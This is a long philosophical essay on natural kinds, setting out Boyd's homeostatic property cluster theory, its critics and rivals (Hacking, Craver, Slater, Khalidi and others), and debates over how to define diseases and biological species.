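The history of genetics shows the difference between programmatic and explanatory definitions. In the early twentieth century, geneticists used "gene" for whatever parents pass to their offspring that accounts for the ratios Gregor Mendel had found in his peas. That definition was programmatic and left open what genes are made of. Biologists later found that genes are stretches of DNA, which cells copy when they divide and use as templates for making proteins and other molecules. This explanatory account doesn't compete with the earlier definition, because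 it explains how something could do what that definition described.

A programmatic definition can also fail. Eighteenth-century chemists defined phlogiston as the substance that escapes when things burn, but no such substance exists. In other cases, two different things may turn out to fit the same definition, as would happen if two infections were making the patients in ward 3 ill.

The choice between strict and cluster definitions arises mostly for explanatory definitions rather than programmatic ones, and it depends on what researchers find. Chemists asked what makes samples of an element behave alike and found a single property, the number of protons in the nucleus. Zoologists who ask what makes tigers alike find a set of traits and several processes that maintain it. A programmatic definition can be short and exact in both cases, so a one-line definition in a textbook doesn't show that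 the things it covers have a one-line explanation.

### Why "tiger" is different from an arbitrary list

Anyone can invent a cluster definition. We could define a "blim" as anything with at least three of these properties: it is orange, it weighs more than 100 kilograms, it was in Paris last Tuesday, its English name begins with T, and it has an odd number of parts. This rule is usable, and some things satisfy it, such as an orange truck that was in Paris last Tuesday. But somebody who learns that a thing is a blim can infer only what the rule guarantees. If a thing has three of the properties, that is no reason to expect a fourth, because nothing connects properties like its colour and where it was last Tuesday.

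"Tiger" works differently. A zoologist who finds only a skull with a tiger's long canine teeth and proportions can infer that the animal had stripes, ate meat, hunted mostly alone and had a mother who suckled it. None of these traits follows logically from the skull's shape. Inheritance and interbreeding keep the traits together, and so does natural selection, since animals whose teeth, muscles and hunting habits didn't suit each other would have left fewer descendants. The same processes operate in tigers that nobody has seen, so zoologists can extend the inference to them.

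Wittgenstein's account of family resemblance describes similarities but doesn't explain why the properties occur together. Boyd added an explanation, which also gives a way to tell which clusters are worth building a science on. He wrote that the unity of such a cluster is "causal rather than conceptual", so it doesn't depend on speakers agreeing which properties count.

If an infection explains why a group of symptoms occur together, doctors can expect a treatment that removes the infection to remove all of them, but not to change the color of the patients' blue gowns. If the rash and the fever have different causes, patients in the next ward may have one without the other, however often the two have occurred together in this ward. A correlation in past cases is therefore only weak evidence for a homeostatic property cluster (HPC) kind. Finding the cause and checking where else it operates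 provides much stronger evidence.

Knowing that some cause exists isn't enough, since the hospital routine is also a cause, and it reliably keeps gowns and lunch times together. A hospital manager might find "inpatient" a useful category for planning meals and laundry. Boyd's theory allows such categories but implies that they support predictions only where their causes operate, so "inpatient" predicts lunch in this hospital, while "ward 3 fever" predicts a rash in the farmer. Philosophers have since asked whether a cluster needs a causal mechanism at all if it is stable enough to rely on.

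### Would a sharper word be a worse one?

Boyd claimed that making some words more precise would damage them. The Australian philosopher Brian Ellis held nearly the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ellis required gaps between natural kinds, because otherwise people, not nature, would have to draw the line between them. Boyd agreed that people would have to draw such a line, but he concluded that they shouldn't, because the blurred boundary is a natural feature of the kind and a sharp one would be artificial.

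Boyd thought that drawing a sharp line between a species and its parent would hide the gradual variation on which evolution depends, and called such a classification "scientifically inappropriate and misleading". He recalled Charles Darwin's observation that a new species can arise only if some populations are intermediate between it and its parent. Suppose that a population splits off and changes steadily for 10,000 generations, until its members could no longer breed with the original stock, and a committee decides that the new species began with generation 5,000. An animal of generation 4,999 and its offspring then belong to different species, although they are as alike as any other parent and child, while generations 5,000 and 10,000 belong to the same species despite all the changes between them. The dividing line marks a difference that explains nothing and ignores others that explain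 a lot. Moving it to another generation would cause the same problem.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the causes vary gradually, with no hidden break. The second is that the word's main purpose is to support explanation and prediction. The third is that people will mistake the line for a discovery, which is needed because a line that everyone knows is a convention would not mislead anyone.

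The first assumption fails whenever a vague cluster turns out to have a sharp cause. Nineteenth-century doctors diagnosed consumption from a cluster of signs such as a persistent cough, fever, weight loss and blood in the sputum. In 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium responsible for most of these cases. Some patients with the classic signs turned out to have other diseases, and some infected people had hardly any signs. Defining the disease by the infection made the term much more precise and more useful, because it helped doctors identify who might infect others and, eventually, which drugs would work. Chemical elements are an even clearer case, because the boundaries between them are exact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, a cluster theorist can accept this, since the theory requires only that a kind's boundaries follow its causes, whether sharp or blurred.

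Boyd could reply that consumption never met his condition, because a better replacement was possible. That reply is consistent, but if only further research can show that no sharper cause exists, scientists can't use the condition at the start of an inquiry as a reason to leave a word vague. They can apply it only to a kind whose causes they already understand fairly well. Biologists understand the origin of species well enough to apply it there.

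The other two assumptions fail more often than Boyd allowed. A government that protects a rare species has to decide whether hybrids are covered, even if no fact settles the matter. A clinical trial needs an entry rule that every hospital applies in the same way. Such a line does little harm if people remember why it was drawn. The harm also depends on how many cases lie near the line and on what the researcher is studying. If one animal in a thousand is intermediate, an arbitrary rule will hardly affect predictions about the other 999. It will do more harm to research on how species form, because the intermediate animals are the subject of that research.

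Leaving the word "species" vague doesn't preserve much information either. A museum that files an intermediate specimen under one species or the other hides the fact that it is intermediate, whether or not the word is precisely defined. The museum preserves that fact by recording the specimen as intermediate and describing it. Boyd's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning against reading significance into an arbitrary line than as a reason never to draw one.

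### Hacking's response

Boyd wrote his 1991 paper as a criticism of Ian Hacking, who had described a tradition of thinking about natural kinds that began in the nineteenth century and objected that recent philosophers were applying the idea to almost everything. Boyd took Hacking to hold that a natural kind must have necessary and sufficient conditions and must not depend on social facts. On this reading, a cluster of properties can't define a natural kind, because people rather than nature hold the cluster together. Boyd argued in reply that species, the standard examples of natural kinds, have no necessary and sufficient conditions.

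In his reply, *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) called Boyd's cluster theory the best recent contribution to the doctrine of natural kinds. He said that philosophers in his own tradition had never cared about necessary and sufficient conditions. Bertrand Russell, for example, had compared natural kinds to neighbourhoods in topology, where points gather around a centre, and Hacking thought that Boyd had supplied a natural explanation of Russell's idea.

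Hacking also thought that the theory solved Nelson Goodman's problem of imperfect community. Among a round red thing, a round wooden thing and a red wooden thing, any two share a property, but no property belongs to all three. A rule that groups things by likeness would therefore wrongly count them as a kind. A common cause gives a reason to accept some groups that share no single property and to reject others, which likeness alone can't do.

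Hacking protested that the quotation Boyd had used against him was taken out of context. The sentence about "people in concert" stated a view that Hacking had, "a little maliciously", attributed to the linguist George Lakoff. Hacking himself had only conjectured that a great many family-resemblance nouns depend on social factors. He added that Boyd's clusters aren't what Wittgenstein meant by family resemblance, because Wittgenstein had deliberately contrasted words like "game" with the names of species. Hacking was right about Wittgenstein, but this doesn't weaken Boyd's theory, which depends on the same contrast between resemblances that have a common cause and those that don't.

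They disagreed more seriously about kinds of people. Hacking had studied classifications such as "child abuse" and "multiple personality", and found that they "loop back" and change the people they describe. Someone who receives a diagnosis learns what is expected of people with it, and may come to behave differently. Doctors then have to revise the description to fit the new behaviour.

Boyd did not deny these effects, but he argued that adopting a classification can change the world only through ordinary causes, such as what people hear, believe and do. He called this principle the metaphysical innocence of social practice. A new diagnosis may change how patients behave next year but can't change what happened in 1850, so historians, at least, can study past societies without their own categories altering the facts. Boyd thought that anyone who holds that looping makes knowledge of present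 societies impossible has a lot to prove, since they would have to doubt, for example, every generalisation about the effect of unemployment on wages. He also allowed that some social categories might be mere ideology, in which case his theory would not apply to them.

Hacking found the principle empty. He pointed out that the habits of wealthy diners and silverware makers presumably work through ordinary causes too, yet Boyd had called "fish fork" a matter of convention. Hacking had spent years scrutinising the influence of classifications and had never said it was inscrutable, the word Boyd kept using. He also did not think prediction and explanation were the most important things about human kinds. He wanted to understand how such classifications affect the kinds of person that people can choose to be, and he refused to be "bullied" into saying whether human kinds are just like natural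 kinds.

Boyd's argument shows that looping doesn't by itself put human kinds outside his theory. His conditions allow a cluster to change and remain the same cluster, and the feedback between a diagnosis and the people who receive it could be one of the causes that hold the cluster together. But this doesn't answer Hacking's complaint that asking whether something is a natural kind is a distraction. A historian could agree that "multiple personality" has causes and supports some predictions, and still learn little from being told that it is a natural kind.

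Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, proposes that Hacking's human kinds are hybrids, each made up of a base kind and a social status attached to it. A person with a psychiatric diagnosis, for example, may have some underlying condition and also the status of a patient, which brings the effects of how other people treat patients. A researcher who finds that people with the diagnosis tend to lose their jobs can't tell from the correlation alone whether the condition or the status is responsible. Laimann argues against the view that instability is what makes these kinds troublesome, because it oversimplifies how scientists study natural kinds. Viruses mutate quickly, for instance, and virologists keep up with them.

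Hacking became more sceptical with time. In *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight* (2007), he argued that some classifications are more natural than others, but there is no such thing as a natural kind. He thought philosophers had by then produced so many incompatible theories, for such different purposes, that no single doctrine remained to defend.

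## Must a mechanism hold the cluster together?

Boyd said little about what the causes behind a cluster must be like. He called them "homeostatic mechanisms", but he let readers take the phrase as a metaphor, and his examples for species ranged from interbreeding to the effects of a shared environment. Philosophers who study explanation in biology use "mechanism" more strictly, for a set of parts whose organised activities do something the parts couldn't do separately, such as the chambers and valves that work together in a heart to pump blood. Most objections to Boyd's theory concern how to tell one mechanism from another or whether every natural kind has one.

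### One disease or two?

If mechanisms define kinds, then discoveries about mechanisms should show scientists when to revise a classification. Researchers who find two mechanisms behind one disease should split it, and those who find one mechanism behind two diseases should merge them. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argued that mechanisms can't provide a neutral basis for splitting or merging kinds, because human interests partly determine where one mechanism ends and another begins, and whether two mechanisms are of the same type.

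The philosopher Chloé de Canson (2026) works through the example of multiple sclerosis in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*. Immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the insulating sheath around nerve fibres, and release signals that attract other immune cells. The damage leaves plaques and disrupts nerve signals. This mechanism explains why patients lose vision when a plaque forms on the optic nerve, why brain scans show lesions, and why drugs that suppress the immune system often help. At this level of detail, all the patients share one mechanism and therefore have one disease.

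Multiple sclerosis can take different courses. In the relapsing-remitting form, other immune cells help to repair some of the myelin, and symptoms partly ease after each attack. In the primary-progressive form, as de Canson describes it, this repair does not happen and the symptoms never ease. A description that includes the repair therefore gives two mechanisms and two diseases, although nothing about the patients has changed. A finer description, down to particular molecules, would split each form again, and a coarser one would merge multiple sclerosis with other diseases in which T cells attack the body's own tissues.

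Craver argues that we must appeal to our interests even if we count only the differences between mechanisms that change how the disease behaves. Any detectable difference changes the behaviour a little, he says, and we can judge which changes are too small to matter only by our interests.

Similar choices arise about where a mechanism begins and ends. The mechanism of multiple sclerosis could start with the T cells or with whatever triggered them. The choice can alter the classification when one cause has several effects or several causes have the same effect. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, give the examples of HIV, which people can catch in several ways that lead to the same damage, and late syphilis, in which one infection can lead to different kinds of damage. A health officer trying to prevent syphilis will group patients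 by the infection, while a surgeon repairing an aorta may care more about the damage, whatever caused it.

Craver had already questioned automatic splitting in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting* (2004). Neuroscientists commonly assume that they must split a supposed kind if separate mechanisms underlie it. Memory is a standard case. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events but could still learn new motor skills. This is strong evidence for two mechanisms, but it doesn't settle whether psychology should drop the word "memory", which might still be useful for questions about both.

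Explaining kinds by mechanisms also risks circularity. The mechanisms that maintain the typical properties of liver cells in different people are separate mechanisms of the same kind. The explanation therefore needs an account of kinds of mechanism, and if that account appeals to further mechanisms, the same problem arises for them. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2014) considers whether the chain might end in parts with strict definitions, such as molecules. He accepts that it might in some cases, but sees no reason to think that it always does.

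De Canson's reply to the problem of detail is that doctors already vary how finely they divide diseases. They sometimes treat multiple sclerosis as one disease and sometimes distinguish its forms, depending on whether the difference matters to the decision at hand. This freedom doesn't make diseases a matter of convention, because describing mechanisms more or less finely only moves a researcher between groups that nest inside one another. Changing the level of detail can't produce a disease made up of only multiple sclerosis and heart disease, because no mechanism underlies just those two.

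Craver's objection seems to count mainly against the hope that mechanisms alone would yield one correct list of kinds. Boyd's view didn't depend on that hope, since he thought natural kinds were products of how scientific practice engages with the world. Onishi and Serpico add that people choose the purpose of a classification, but the world determines how well the classification serves that purpose. Whether a drug helps patients with both forms of multiple sclerosis, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But two researchers with different purposes may need different classifications, and no further study of the mechanism will show that one of the classifications is wrong.

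### Categories that the theory leaves out

Ereshefsky and Reydon object more broadly that Boyd's theory doesn't match the classifications of successful science. Some of their counterexamples are categories that scientists define without reference to causes. Microbiologists, for example, commonly sort bacteria into species in three steps. They first build a family tree from a gene that all the organisms have, usually the one for 16S rRNA. They then measure how well DNA from two strains pairs up, and normally put the strains in the same species if the match is at least 70%. Finally, they check as many observable traits as they can. The 70% threshold is the level at which similarity in DNA and similarity in observable traits tend to coincide, and no theory singles it out. The aim is stable groups that any laboratory can identify.

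A defender of Boyd can say that causes must keep these species together even if microbiologists don't mention them. Ereshefsky and Reydon call this a philosophical overlay on scientific practice. But the coincidence at 70% still needs explaining, and shared ancestry is an obvious possible explanation. The example shows that scientists can find a good category without knowing or caring about its causes, but not that the category would work without those causes.

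Functional categories, which group things by what they do, are a harder case. Molecular biologists count a stretch of DNA as a gene because it helps make a product such as a protein. One stretch can contribute to several products, several separate stretches can contribute to one, and a stretch that works in one species may have a counterpart in another that does nothing. Genes therefore don't need to share a cluster of structural properties, any more than predators need to share an anatomy. Boyd's theory can include such categories only if a fairly small cluster of shared properties is enough. "Gene" may qualify, because a biologist who learns that a sequence is a gene can expect to find control sequences that affect when cells use it.

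Ereshefsky and Reydon's last group is heterostatic kinds, their term for categories whose members differ in regular ways. Within a species, for example, caterpillars look different from butterflies, and brown female mallards look different from green-headed males. Boyd suggested that all members of a species share conditional properties, such as having certain plumage if male and at a certain stage of moulting. Ereshefsky and Reydon find this empty. They say that no biological mechanism supports the claim that a female duck would have a green head if she were male, and that the same claim could be made about the Eiffel Tower.

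The duck is a poor example, though, because oestrogen keeps a female mallard's plumage brown, and females whose ovaries stop working sometimes grow green heads. The conditional property therefore has a cause in the duck but not in the tower. Boyd's theory can cover regular differences among members of a kind if it allows causes to maintain a pattern of forms as well as a likeness. This is a real change, because it gives up the idea that members of a kind must resemble each other in most respects.

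Boyd's theory may also be too broad. If two animal lineages with separate histories came to share the same cluster of properties for the same sorts of reasons, his conditions would seem to make them one species, but taxonomists who classify by ancestry would count two.

### A test for classifications

In place of Boyd's theory, Ereshefsky and Reydon propose a test for what they call classificatory programs. A program has an aim, some rules for sorting things, and the classification that results. It picks out natural kinds if it meets three conditions:

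1. The sorting rules serve the aim.
2. Scientists can test the rules, or the assumptions behind the aim, against evidence.
3. The program isn't doing worse than its rivals at extending its classifications successfully.

The phenetic school of taxonomy, influential in the 1960s and 1970s, fails the first condition. Its members plotted organisms as points in a space of traits and looked for dense clusters, much as in Yudkowsky's picture of birds, and they wanted to do this without theoretical assumptions. But organisms are similar in indefinitely many ways, so somebody has to choose which traits to plot, and that choice needs a theory. Phlogiston theory was testable but failed its tests. William Macleay's early nineteenth-century system, which arranged animals in nested circles of five, lost out to classifications by descent because naturalists didn't find the patterns it predicted.

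This test admits the bacterial species, the genes and the ducks without any argument about mechanisms, but it may admit too much. Few people would call a postcode area a natural kind, yet postcodes serve their aim of getting letters delivered, postal workers can check whether a house is on the right round, and a good system extends easily to new streets and outperforms its rivals. Ereshefsky and Reydon deliberately don't require natural kinds to support inferences to new cases, and without that requirement it is hard to say what postcodes lack.

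### Two questions about kinds

In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus (2014) attributes much of the dispute to treating two questions as one. His taxonomy question is what distinguishes natural kinds from arbitrary categories, and his ontology question is what in the world makes a particular category a natural kind. A chemist can explain what unifies the samples of an element without taking a view on whether species or mental states are natural kinds.

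Many philosophers have taken Boyd to answer both questions at once, by equating natural kinds with homeostatic property clusters. Magnus gives two counterexamples. Electrons are a natural kind, but no process maintains their properties. The second example, chartered accountants, was first raised as a problem for Boyd by the philosopher Dominic Murphy. Accountants share many properties because they all passed the same exams, so causes hold the cluster together, but if that were enough to make a natural kind, almost any category might qualify. Magnus thinks one could find a sillier case for anyone who accepts accountants as a natural kind.

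According to Magnus, Boyd never equated natural kinds with homeostatic property clusters. Boyd described the clusters as one class of natural kinds, and held that a kind is natural because it is useful for induction and explanation. That usefulness answers the taxonomy question of which categories are natural kinds, while the clusters answer the ontology question of what a kind is, and only for some kinds. Magnus similarly holds that a natural kind is a category that a successful science of some subject can't do without, and that many such categories turn out to be homeostatic property clusters.

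Magnus also separates clusters that depend on a shared history from clusters that don't. All mallards descend from common ancestors, so an identical bird on a distant planet wouldn't be a mallard. Water on that planet would still be water, because the same sort of process holds its properties together wherever hydrogen and oxygen combine in the right way.

On this reading, the functional categories and the bacterial species are no longer counterexamples to Boyd's theory, since he can accept them as natural kinds unified by something other than a homeostatic mechanism. But the theory becomes less informative. To decide whether a disputed category is a natural kind, a philosopher has to ask whether a successful science needs it, which is often what the scientists were already disputing.

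### Slater's stable clusters

Slater proposes to drop the mechanism and require only the stability it was supposed to provide. He gives the example of his guest room, which has its own thermostat. The thermostat holds the temperature steady only while it has power and the wiring works, so knowing that there is a thermostat is not enough to know that the room will stay warm. Any homeostatic mechanism could likewise be interrupted, so people need to know that the cluster itself is stable.

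Slater also argues that clusters can be stable without a mechanism. Suppose that in some species of bird, individuals with very small or very large beaks survive better than those in between. Natural selection is then pulling the species apart, but over many generations, so an ecologist studying the birds this year can still rely on their typical traits. Someone might answer that reproduction keeps the traits together by copying them, but Slater thinks it is ad hoc to count copying as the mechanism only while selection isn't undoing its effects. This is one of his weaker arguments, because two causes can act in opposite directions at once, and inheritance plainly helps to explain why this year's chicks resemble their parents. Slater doesn't claim that his objections are decisive.

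His positive account depends on what he calls cliquish stability. Suppose Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim form a clique. Anyone who sees Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can expect Sarah and Tim to be there too, even if the group will soon move on. Properties can behave in the same way. Let C be a cluster of properties, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be smaller groups taken from it. Slater's definition then amounts to two conditions:

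1. For many of the smaller groups, a thing that has the properties in Sᵢ probably has most of the rest of C. In other words, P(C | Sᵢ) is high, where "C" stands for having a good many of the cluster's properties.
2. P(C | Sᵢ) would still have been high if circumstances had differed in any way that matters to the science in question and that the laws of nature allow.

The blim fails the first condition because three of its properties don't help predict a fourth. The blue gowns and noon lunches in ward 3 meet the first condition inside the hospital, but they meet the second only for fields, such as hospital management, that can treat the routine as fixed.

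Slater accepts this dependence on the subject. He borrows from the philosopher Marc Lange a generalisation from anthropology, that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A. The proposed explanation is that the small group who crossed from Siberia happened to lack the gene variant for type B, so the pattern might never have arisen if a winter more than 12,000 years ago had been warmer. That possibility matters to a historian of migration but not to an emergency doctor, because the pattern would still have held if the ambulance had arrived sooner or the patient had worn a different shirt.

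Onishi and Serpico object that stability alone can't explain how scientists extend a cluster to newly discovered properties. In 2013 Burrows and Sutton reported that young planthoppers, which are jumping insects, have interlocking gears on their hind legs that synchronise the legs in a jump. A biologist who found the gears in one young planthopper would expect to find them in others, but wouldn't expect the others to share a scar on its leg. The stable cluster biologists already knew contains neither gears nor scars, so it gives no reason to treat them differently.

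Slater could answer that biologists have examined many insects and learned that complicated structures are usually common to a species while scars aren't. This pattern might itself be stable, whatever explains it. But to apply it, a biologist has to recognise that the gears grew and the scar came from an accident, which is a judgment about causes. A cluster may not need a known mechanism to support predictions about the properties already on its list, but adding to the list without some idea of the causes is much riskier.

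### Khalidi's nodes

Khalidi (2018), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, explains the cluster by causes but doesn't require them to form a mechanism. On his account, a natural kind has a few core properties that give rise to many others. Gold's core properties are having 79 protons and a number of neutrons that makes the nucleus stable. These determine the size of the atom and how much energy it takes to remove an electron. In a large collection of gold atoms at a suitable temperature, they also produce the yellow colour, the high density and the other properties that people notice.

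Khalidi represents natural kinds with a graph in which nodes stand for properties and arrows run from causes to effects. A natural kind is a node that leads to many others, directly or through other properties. Some purely conventional social categories have no such node, though Khalidi thinks other social categories may be natural kinds. His theory covers more cases than a strict reading of Boyd's, because the number of protons in a nucleus has effects but isn't a mechanism.

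Khalidi's account deals better than Slater's with things that change. Ice, liquid water and steam have very different clusters of properties, and Slater can list a stable cluster for each range of temperature. Onishi and Serpico argue that such lists don't explain why all three are states of one substance. On Khalidi's graph, the same core produces all three clusters under different conditions.

But someone has to decide what goes into the graph. Gold is solid at one temperature and liquid at another, and Onishi and Serpico ask why temperature should be a background condition rather than part of the node, which would make solid and liquid gold different kinds. They also point out that uranium-238 decays into thorium-234, so all the properties of that thorium atom are effects of something earlier. If effects can't be core properties, thorium isn't a natural kind. Khalidi could reply that the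 relevant order of causes is the one within the atom, and that 90 protons give thorium its chemistry however the atom came about. The question about temperature is harder to dismiss. A chemist and a metal caster might well draw different graphs, which raises Craver's problem again.

### Electrons

Every electron has the same mass, electric charge and spin. As far as physicists know, nothing keeps these properties together. They measure the mass and put its value into the standard model, their theory of elementary particles. The rival accounts differ on this case.

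| Account | What makes a natural kind | Are electrons one? |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd's clusters, if they define all natural kinds | Causes keep the properties together | No |
| Magnus, and Boyd as Magnus reads him | A successful science needs the category | Yes, but not a homeostatic cluster |
| Ereshefsky and Reydon | The classification is coherent, testable and not behind its rivals | Yes |
| Slater | Some of the properties reliably indicate the rest | Yes, a perfect cluster |
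| Khalidi | Core properties cause many others | Disputed |

Slater adds that electrons depend less on anyone's interests than most kinds do, because any science that had reason to deal with them would find the same cluster. Onishi and Serpico say that elementary particles fall outside Khalidi's theory, since he allows that the combination of their properties may be a brute fact. But Khalidi's definition seems to leave room for them. An electron's mass and charge help determine how sharply its path bends in a magnetic field, so they could be core properties even if nothing caused them to occur together.

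An adequate account of natural kinds must include electrons, whose properties aren't held together by a mechanism, so a mechanism can't be a requirement for all natural kinds. But we can infer little about loose clusters from electrons, which have no missing properties or borderline cases and can be defined strictly by mass, charge and spin. In a loose cluster, something produces the exceptions and something else keeps them fairly rare. A loose cluster could in principle be stable for no reason, but the biological examples that critics offer all involve inheritance, which is a cause even if it isn't strictly a mechanism.

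### Diseases without mechanisms

De Canson defends a narrower requirement than the one to which electrons are a counterexample. If individual diseases are natural kinds, de Canson argues, they are homeostatic property clusters in a fairly strict sense, because in each case an underlying mechanism explains the symptoms, test results, response to treatment and likely course. A disease can meet this requirement before anyone has discovered its mechanism. De Canson answers Craver's objection and also the objection that some diseases have no mechanism.

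A shortage of iron, for instance, looks like a state of the body rather than a process. De Canson replies that people with slightly low iron often have no symptoms, and that a shortage alone isn't a disease. It becomes part of one, iron deficiency anaemia, when the body can't make enough haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The tissues then get too little oxygen, which explains the breathlessness and fatigue, so the disease does have a mechanism.

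Injuries are more difficult. A broken bone is a state too, and the break seems enough to explain the pain and the X-ray. De Canson accepts that injuries don't qualify, but replies that doctors and medical scientists don't call them diseases, even though philosophers of medicine often do. This fits medical usage, but it keeps the requirement by applying it to fewer categories. Someone who hears that a patient has a broken wrist can predict pain, swelling, a line on the X-ray and several weeks of healing, which is as much as a doctor can predict from the names of many diseases. If "broken wrist" supports predictions that well, a theory of the categories medicine relies on has to include it, and Slater's or Khalidi's account does so more easily than one that requires a mechanism.

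## Are biological species clusters of properties?

Species were Boyd's clearest example of a homeostatic property cluster, and his critics have also concentrated on them. A definition of "tiger" would settle which animals are tigers, while a definition of "species" would settle which groups of organisms are species. Chemistry has strict definitions of both kinds. Gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons, and an element is a substance whose atoms all have the same number of protons. Chemists know from the general definition what to look for when they define a particular element. Biologists have had trouble defining both particular species and "species" itself.

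### Why strict definitions of "tiger" fail

A strict definition of "tiger" can't rely on stripes, because a few captive tigers are almost plain white, and zebras and some house cats have stripes. Requiring more traits would exclude zebras, but it would also exclude more tigers, since a cub can be born without a tail or with a deformed jaw. A definition by DNA has the same problem. Even if geneticists found a sequence that every living tiger had and no other animal did, a mutation could change it in the next cub. Zoologists would still classify that cub as a tiger, because it would have two tiger parents, grow up like any other tiger and later mate with tigers.

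In *The effect of essentialism on taxonomy*, Hull (1965) blamed two thousand years of stasis in taxonomy on the search for definitions that list the essential traits of each species. Evolution makes such definitions harder to find because a species can gradually lose a trait that all its earlier members had. Hybrids also make it harder, since many coyotes in eastern North America carry wolf and dog genes, and a list of traits that separates typical wolves from typical coyotes won't sort all the animals in between.

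Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out in 1980 that change alone doesn't refute essences. A nitrogen nucleus struck by an alpha particle can turn into oxygen, and nobody concludes that nitrogen and oxygen lack essences. In *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007) find a deeper problem for essentialism in the variation within species. A physicist who has studied one electron knows what to expect of the rest. Tigers differ from one another, and biologists need those differences to explain evolution, because natural selection can act on a trait only while members of the population differ in it. Treating the differences as departures from the proper tiger would leave out part of that explanation.

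Wilson and colleagues infer from the variation within species that no trait belongs to every member of a species. This doesn't quite follow, because things can vary a good deal and still share a hidden property that explains their other shared properties. Chlorine atoms, for example, differ in mass but all have 17 protons. The missing step is that a mutant cub could lack any inherited trait, even one deep inside the animal, and still belong to its parents' species.

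Hull's historical account has held up less well than his logical argument. Wilson and colleagues cite historians who reject the standard story that Linnaeus and other naturalists before Darwin were essentialists.

### Devitt's defence of essences

Michael Devitt, a philosopher at the City University of New York, argued in 2008 that species have essences that lie at least partly inside the organisms, mostly in their genes. Biologists explain why an animal has stripes by saying that it is a tiger. Devitt thought this explains the stripes only if being a tiger involves something inside the animal that makes them grow. Ancestry explains how tigers came to have the relevant genes, but each tiger's own genes and cells produce its stripes.

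The point about explanation is a good one, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Devitt's. To explain why tigers usually have stripes, a biologist needs most tigers to have the genes and the development that produce stripes, but doesn't need any one of those genes to be present in every tiger. *Historical Biological Essentialism* (Devitt 2018) counts five published critics of the earlier article as part of the consensus against it, and also gives ancestry a place in the essence. An essence that combined a line of descent with a large set of genes, a few of which might be missing in any animal, would be hard to distinguish from one of Boyd's clusters.

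### Lions, tigers and the word "species"

The best-known definition of the species category comes from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who defined a species as a group of populations that actually or potentially interbreed and are reproductively isolated from other such groups.

Lions and tigers have bred with each other in zoos since the nineteenth century. The male hybrids seem to be sterile, but some of the females have had cubs. A test based only on the ability to interbreed would therefore count lions and tigers as one species. A test that counts only breeding in the wild would separate them, because zoologists have no confirmed record of a wild hybrid, even though the two animals once shared parts of Asia. But it would also separate the tigers of Sumatra from those of Siberia, which have had no chance to meet for thousands of years.

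The word "potentially" is supposed to include Sumatran tigers in the same species as other tigers and exclude lions. Mayr counted only obstacles in the organisms, such as their anatomy and mating habits, so his definition correctly doesn't treat Sumatran tigers as a separate species just because the sea isolates them. The obstacle between lions and tigers is a matter of degree, though, because they interbreed in captivity but their male offspring are sterile. The definition also can't classify organisms that reproduce asexually, and palaeontologists can't test whether two fossil animals would have mated.

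Biologists have therefore proposed many other definitions, based on descent, ecological role or overall likeness. A list from 1997 had 25, and Doyle (2022), in *Cell types as species*, cites a later count of 34. Wilson and colleagues propose that the category "species" is itself a homeostatic property cluster, whose members are species such as the tiger. Most species, they say, share most of these features:

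- their members have traits and genes in common, some of them found in no other species
- their members descend from one founding population
- genes flow among their members
- their members can breed with each other but not with members of many other species
- their members occupy the same ecological niche
- their members face similar selection pressures
- their members share limits on how they can develop
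- the species evolves as a unit, independently of others

Tigers and lions meet nearly all of these criteria for being separate species. They look different, live and hunt differently, and have evolved separately for a few million years. Only the barrier to breeding is incomplete, and under a cluster definition, one partly unmet criterion doesn't make them a single species.

Marc Ereshefsky drew the opposite conclusion from the variety of definitions. He proposed replacing the word "species" with three terms, one for groups that interbreed, one for groups united by descent and one for groups shaped by the same ecological pressures. Wilson and colleagues answer that these features usually occur together and help to cause one another. Interbreeding spreads genes through a population, and shared genes help to make its members able and inclined to mate. Using three terms would hide that connection,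 though it would be more useful for organisms in which the features don't occur together, such as bacteria, which don't interbreed as animals do.

Kevin de Queiroz, a zoologist at the Smithsonian Institution, proposed a single species concept that does not rely on a cluster. He defines a species as a lineage of populations that evolves separately from others, and treats the rival definitions as criteria for recognising when a lineage has separated. As Doyle explains, new lineages meet these criteria in different orders. One pair may look different long before its members stop interbreeding, while another may lose the ability to interbreed but still look the same. Between the stages when everyone recognises one species and when everyone recognises two, the answer depends on which criterion a biologist ranks highest. The definition of the category is therefore strict in form, but its edges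 remain blurred because populations can be more or less separate. The dispute about lions and tigers becomes a question about how far their lineages have separated.

### Species as individuals

The biologist Michael Ghiselin in 1974 and Hull in 1978 concluded that a species is an individual, a single thing spread out in space and time, rather than a kind. A species begins when a population splits off, changes over time, and ends in extinction. A tiger is part of its species much as a liver is part of a body, and the species name works like the name "Aristotle". The parts of a body needn't be alike, so variation within a species is no longer a difficulty. Doyle quotes Hull's contrast with the elements, whose "slots in the periodic table remain forever open". An atom with 79 protons is gold wherever and whenever it forms, but if a bird just like the dodo evolved tomorrow on another island,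 it would not be a dodo, just as a man who looked like Aristotle would not be Aristotle.

Doyle describes this view as widely accepted among systematists, the biologists who study the diversity of organisms and their relationships. Wilson and colleagues object that it doesn't generalise, because biologists also rely on categories such as "predator", and nobody thinks the world's predators together form one individual. They also doubt that species hold together as bodies do, because a body's organs touch and interact, whereas a tiger in Sumatra and a tiger in Siberia don't interact at all.

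Brigandt, in *Natural Kinds in Evolution and Systematics*, uses a distinction between two sorts of cohesion. Members of a group may interact, as neighbours do when they meet and lobby the council. They may also respond alike without interacting, as neighbours who never speak do when they all light candles and ring the electricity company in a power cut. Species have little cohesion of the first sort and a lot of the second, because their members have similar genes and often face similar conditions.

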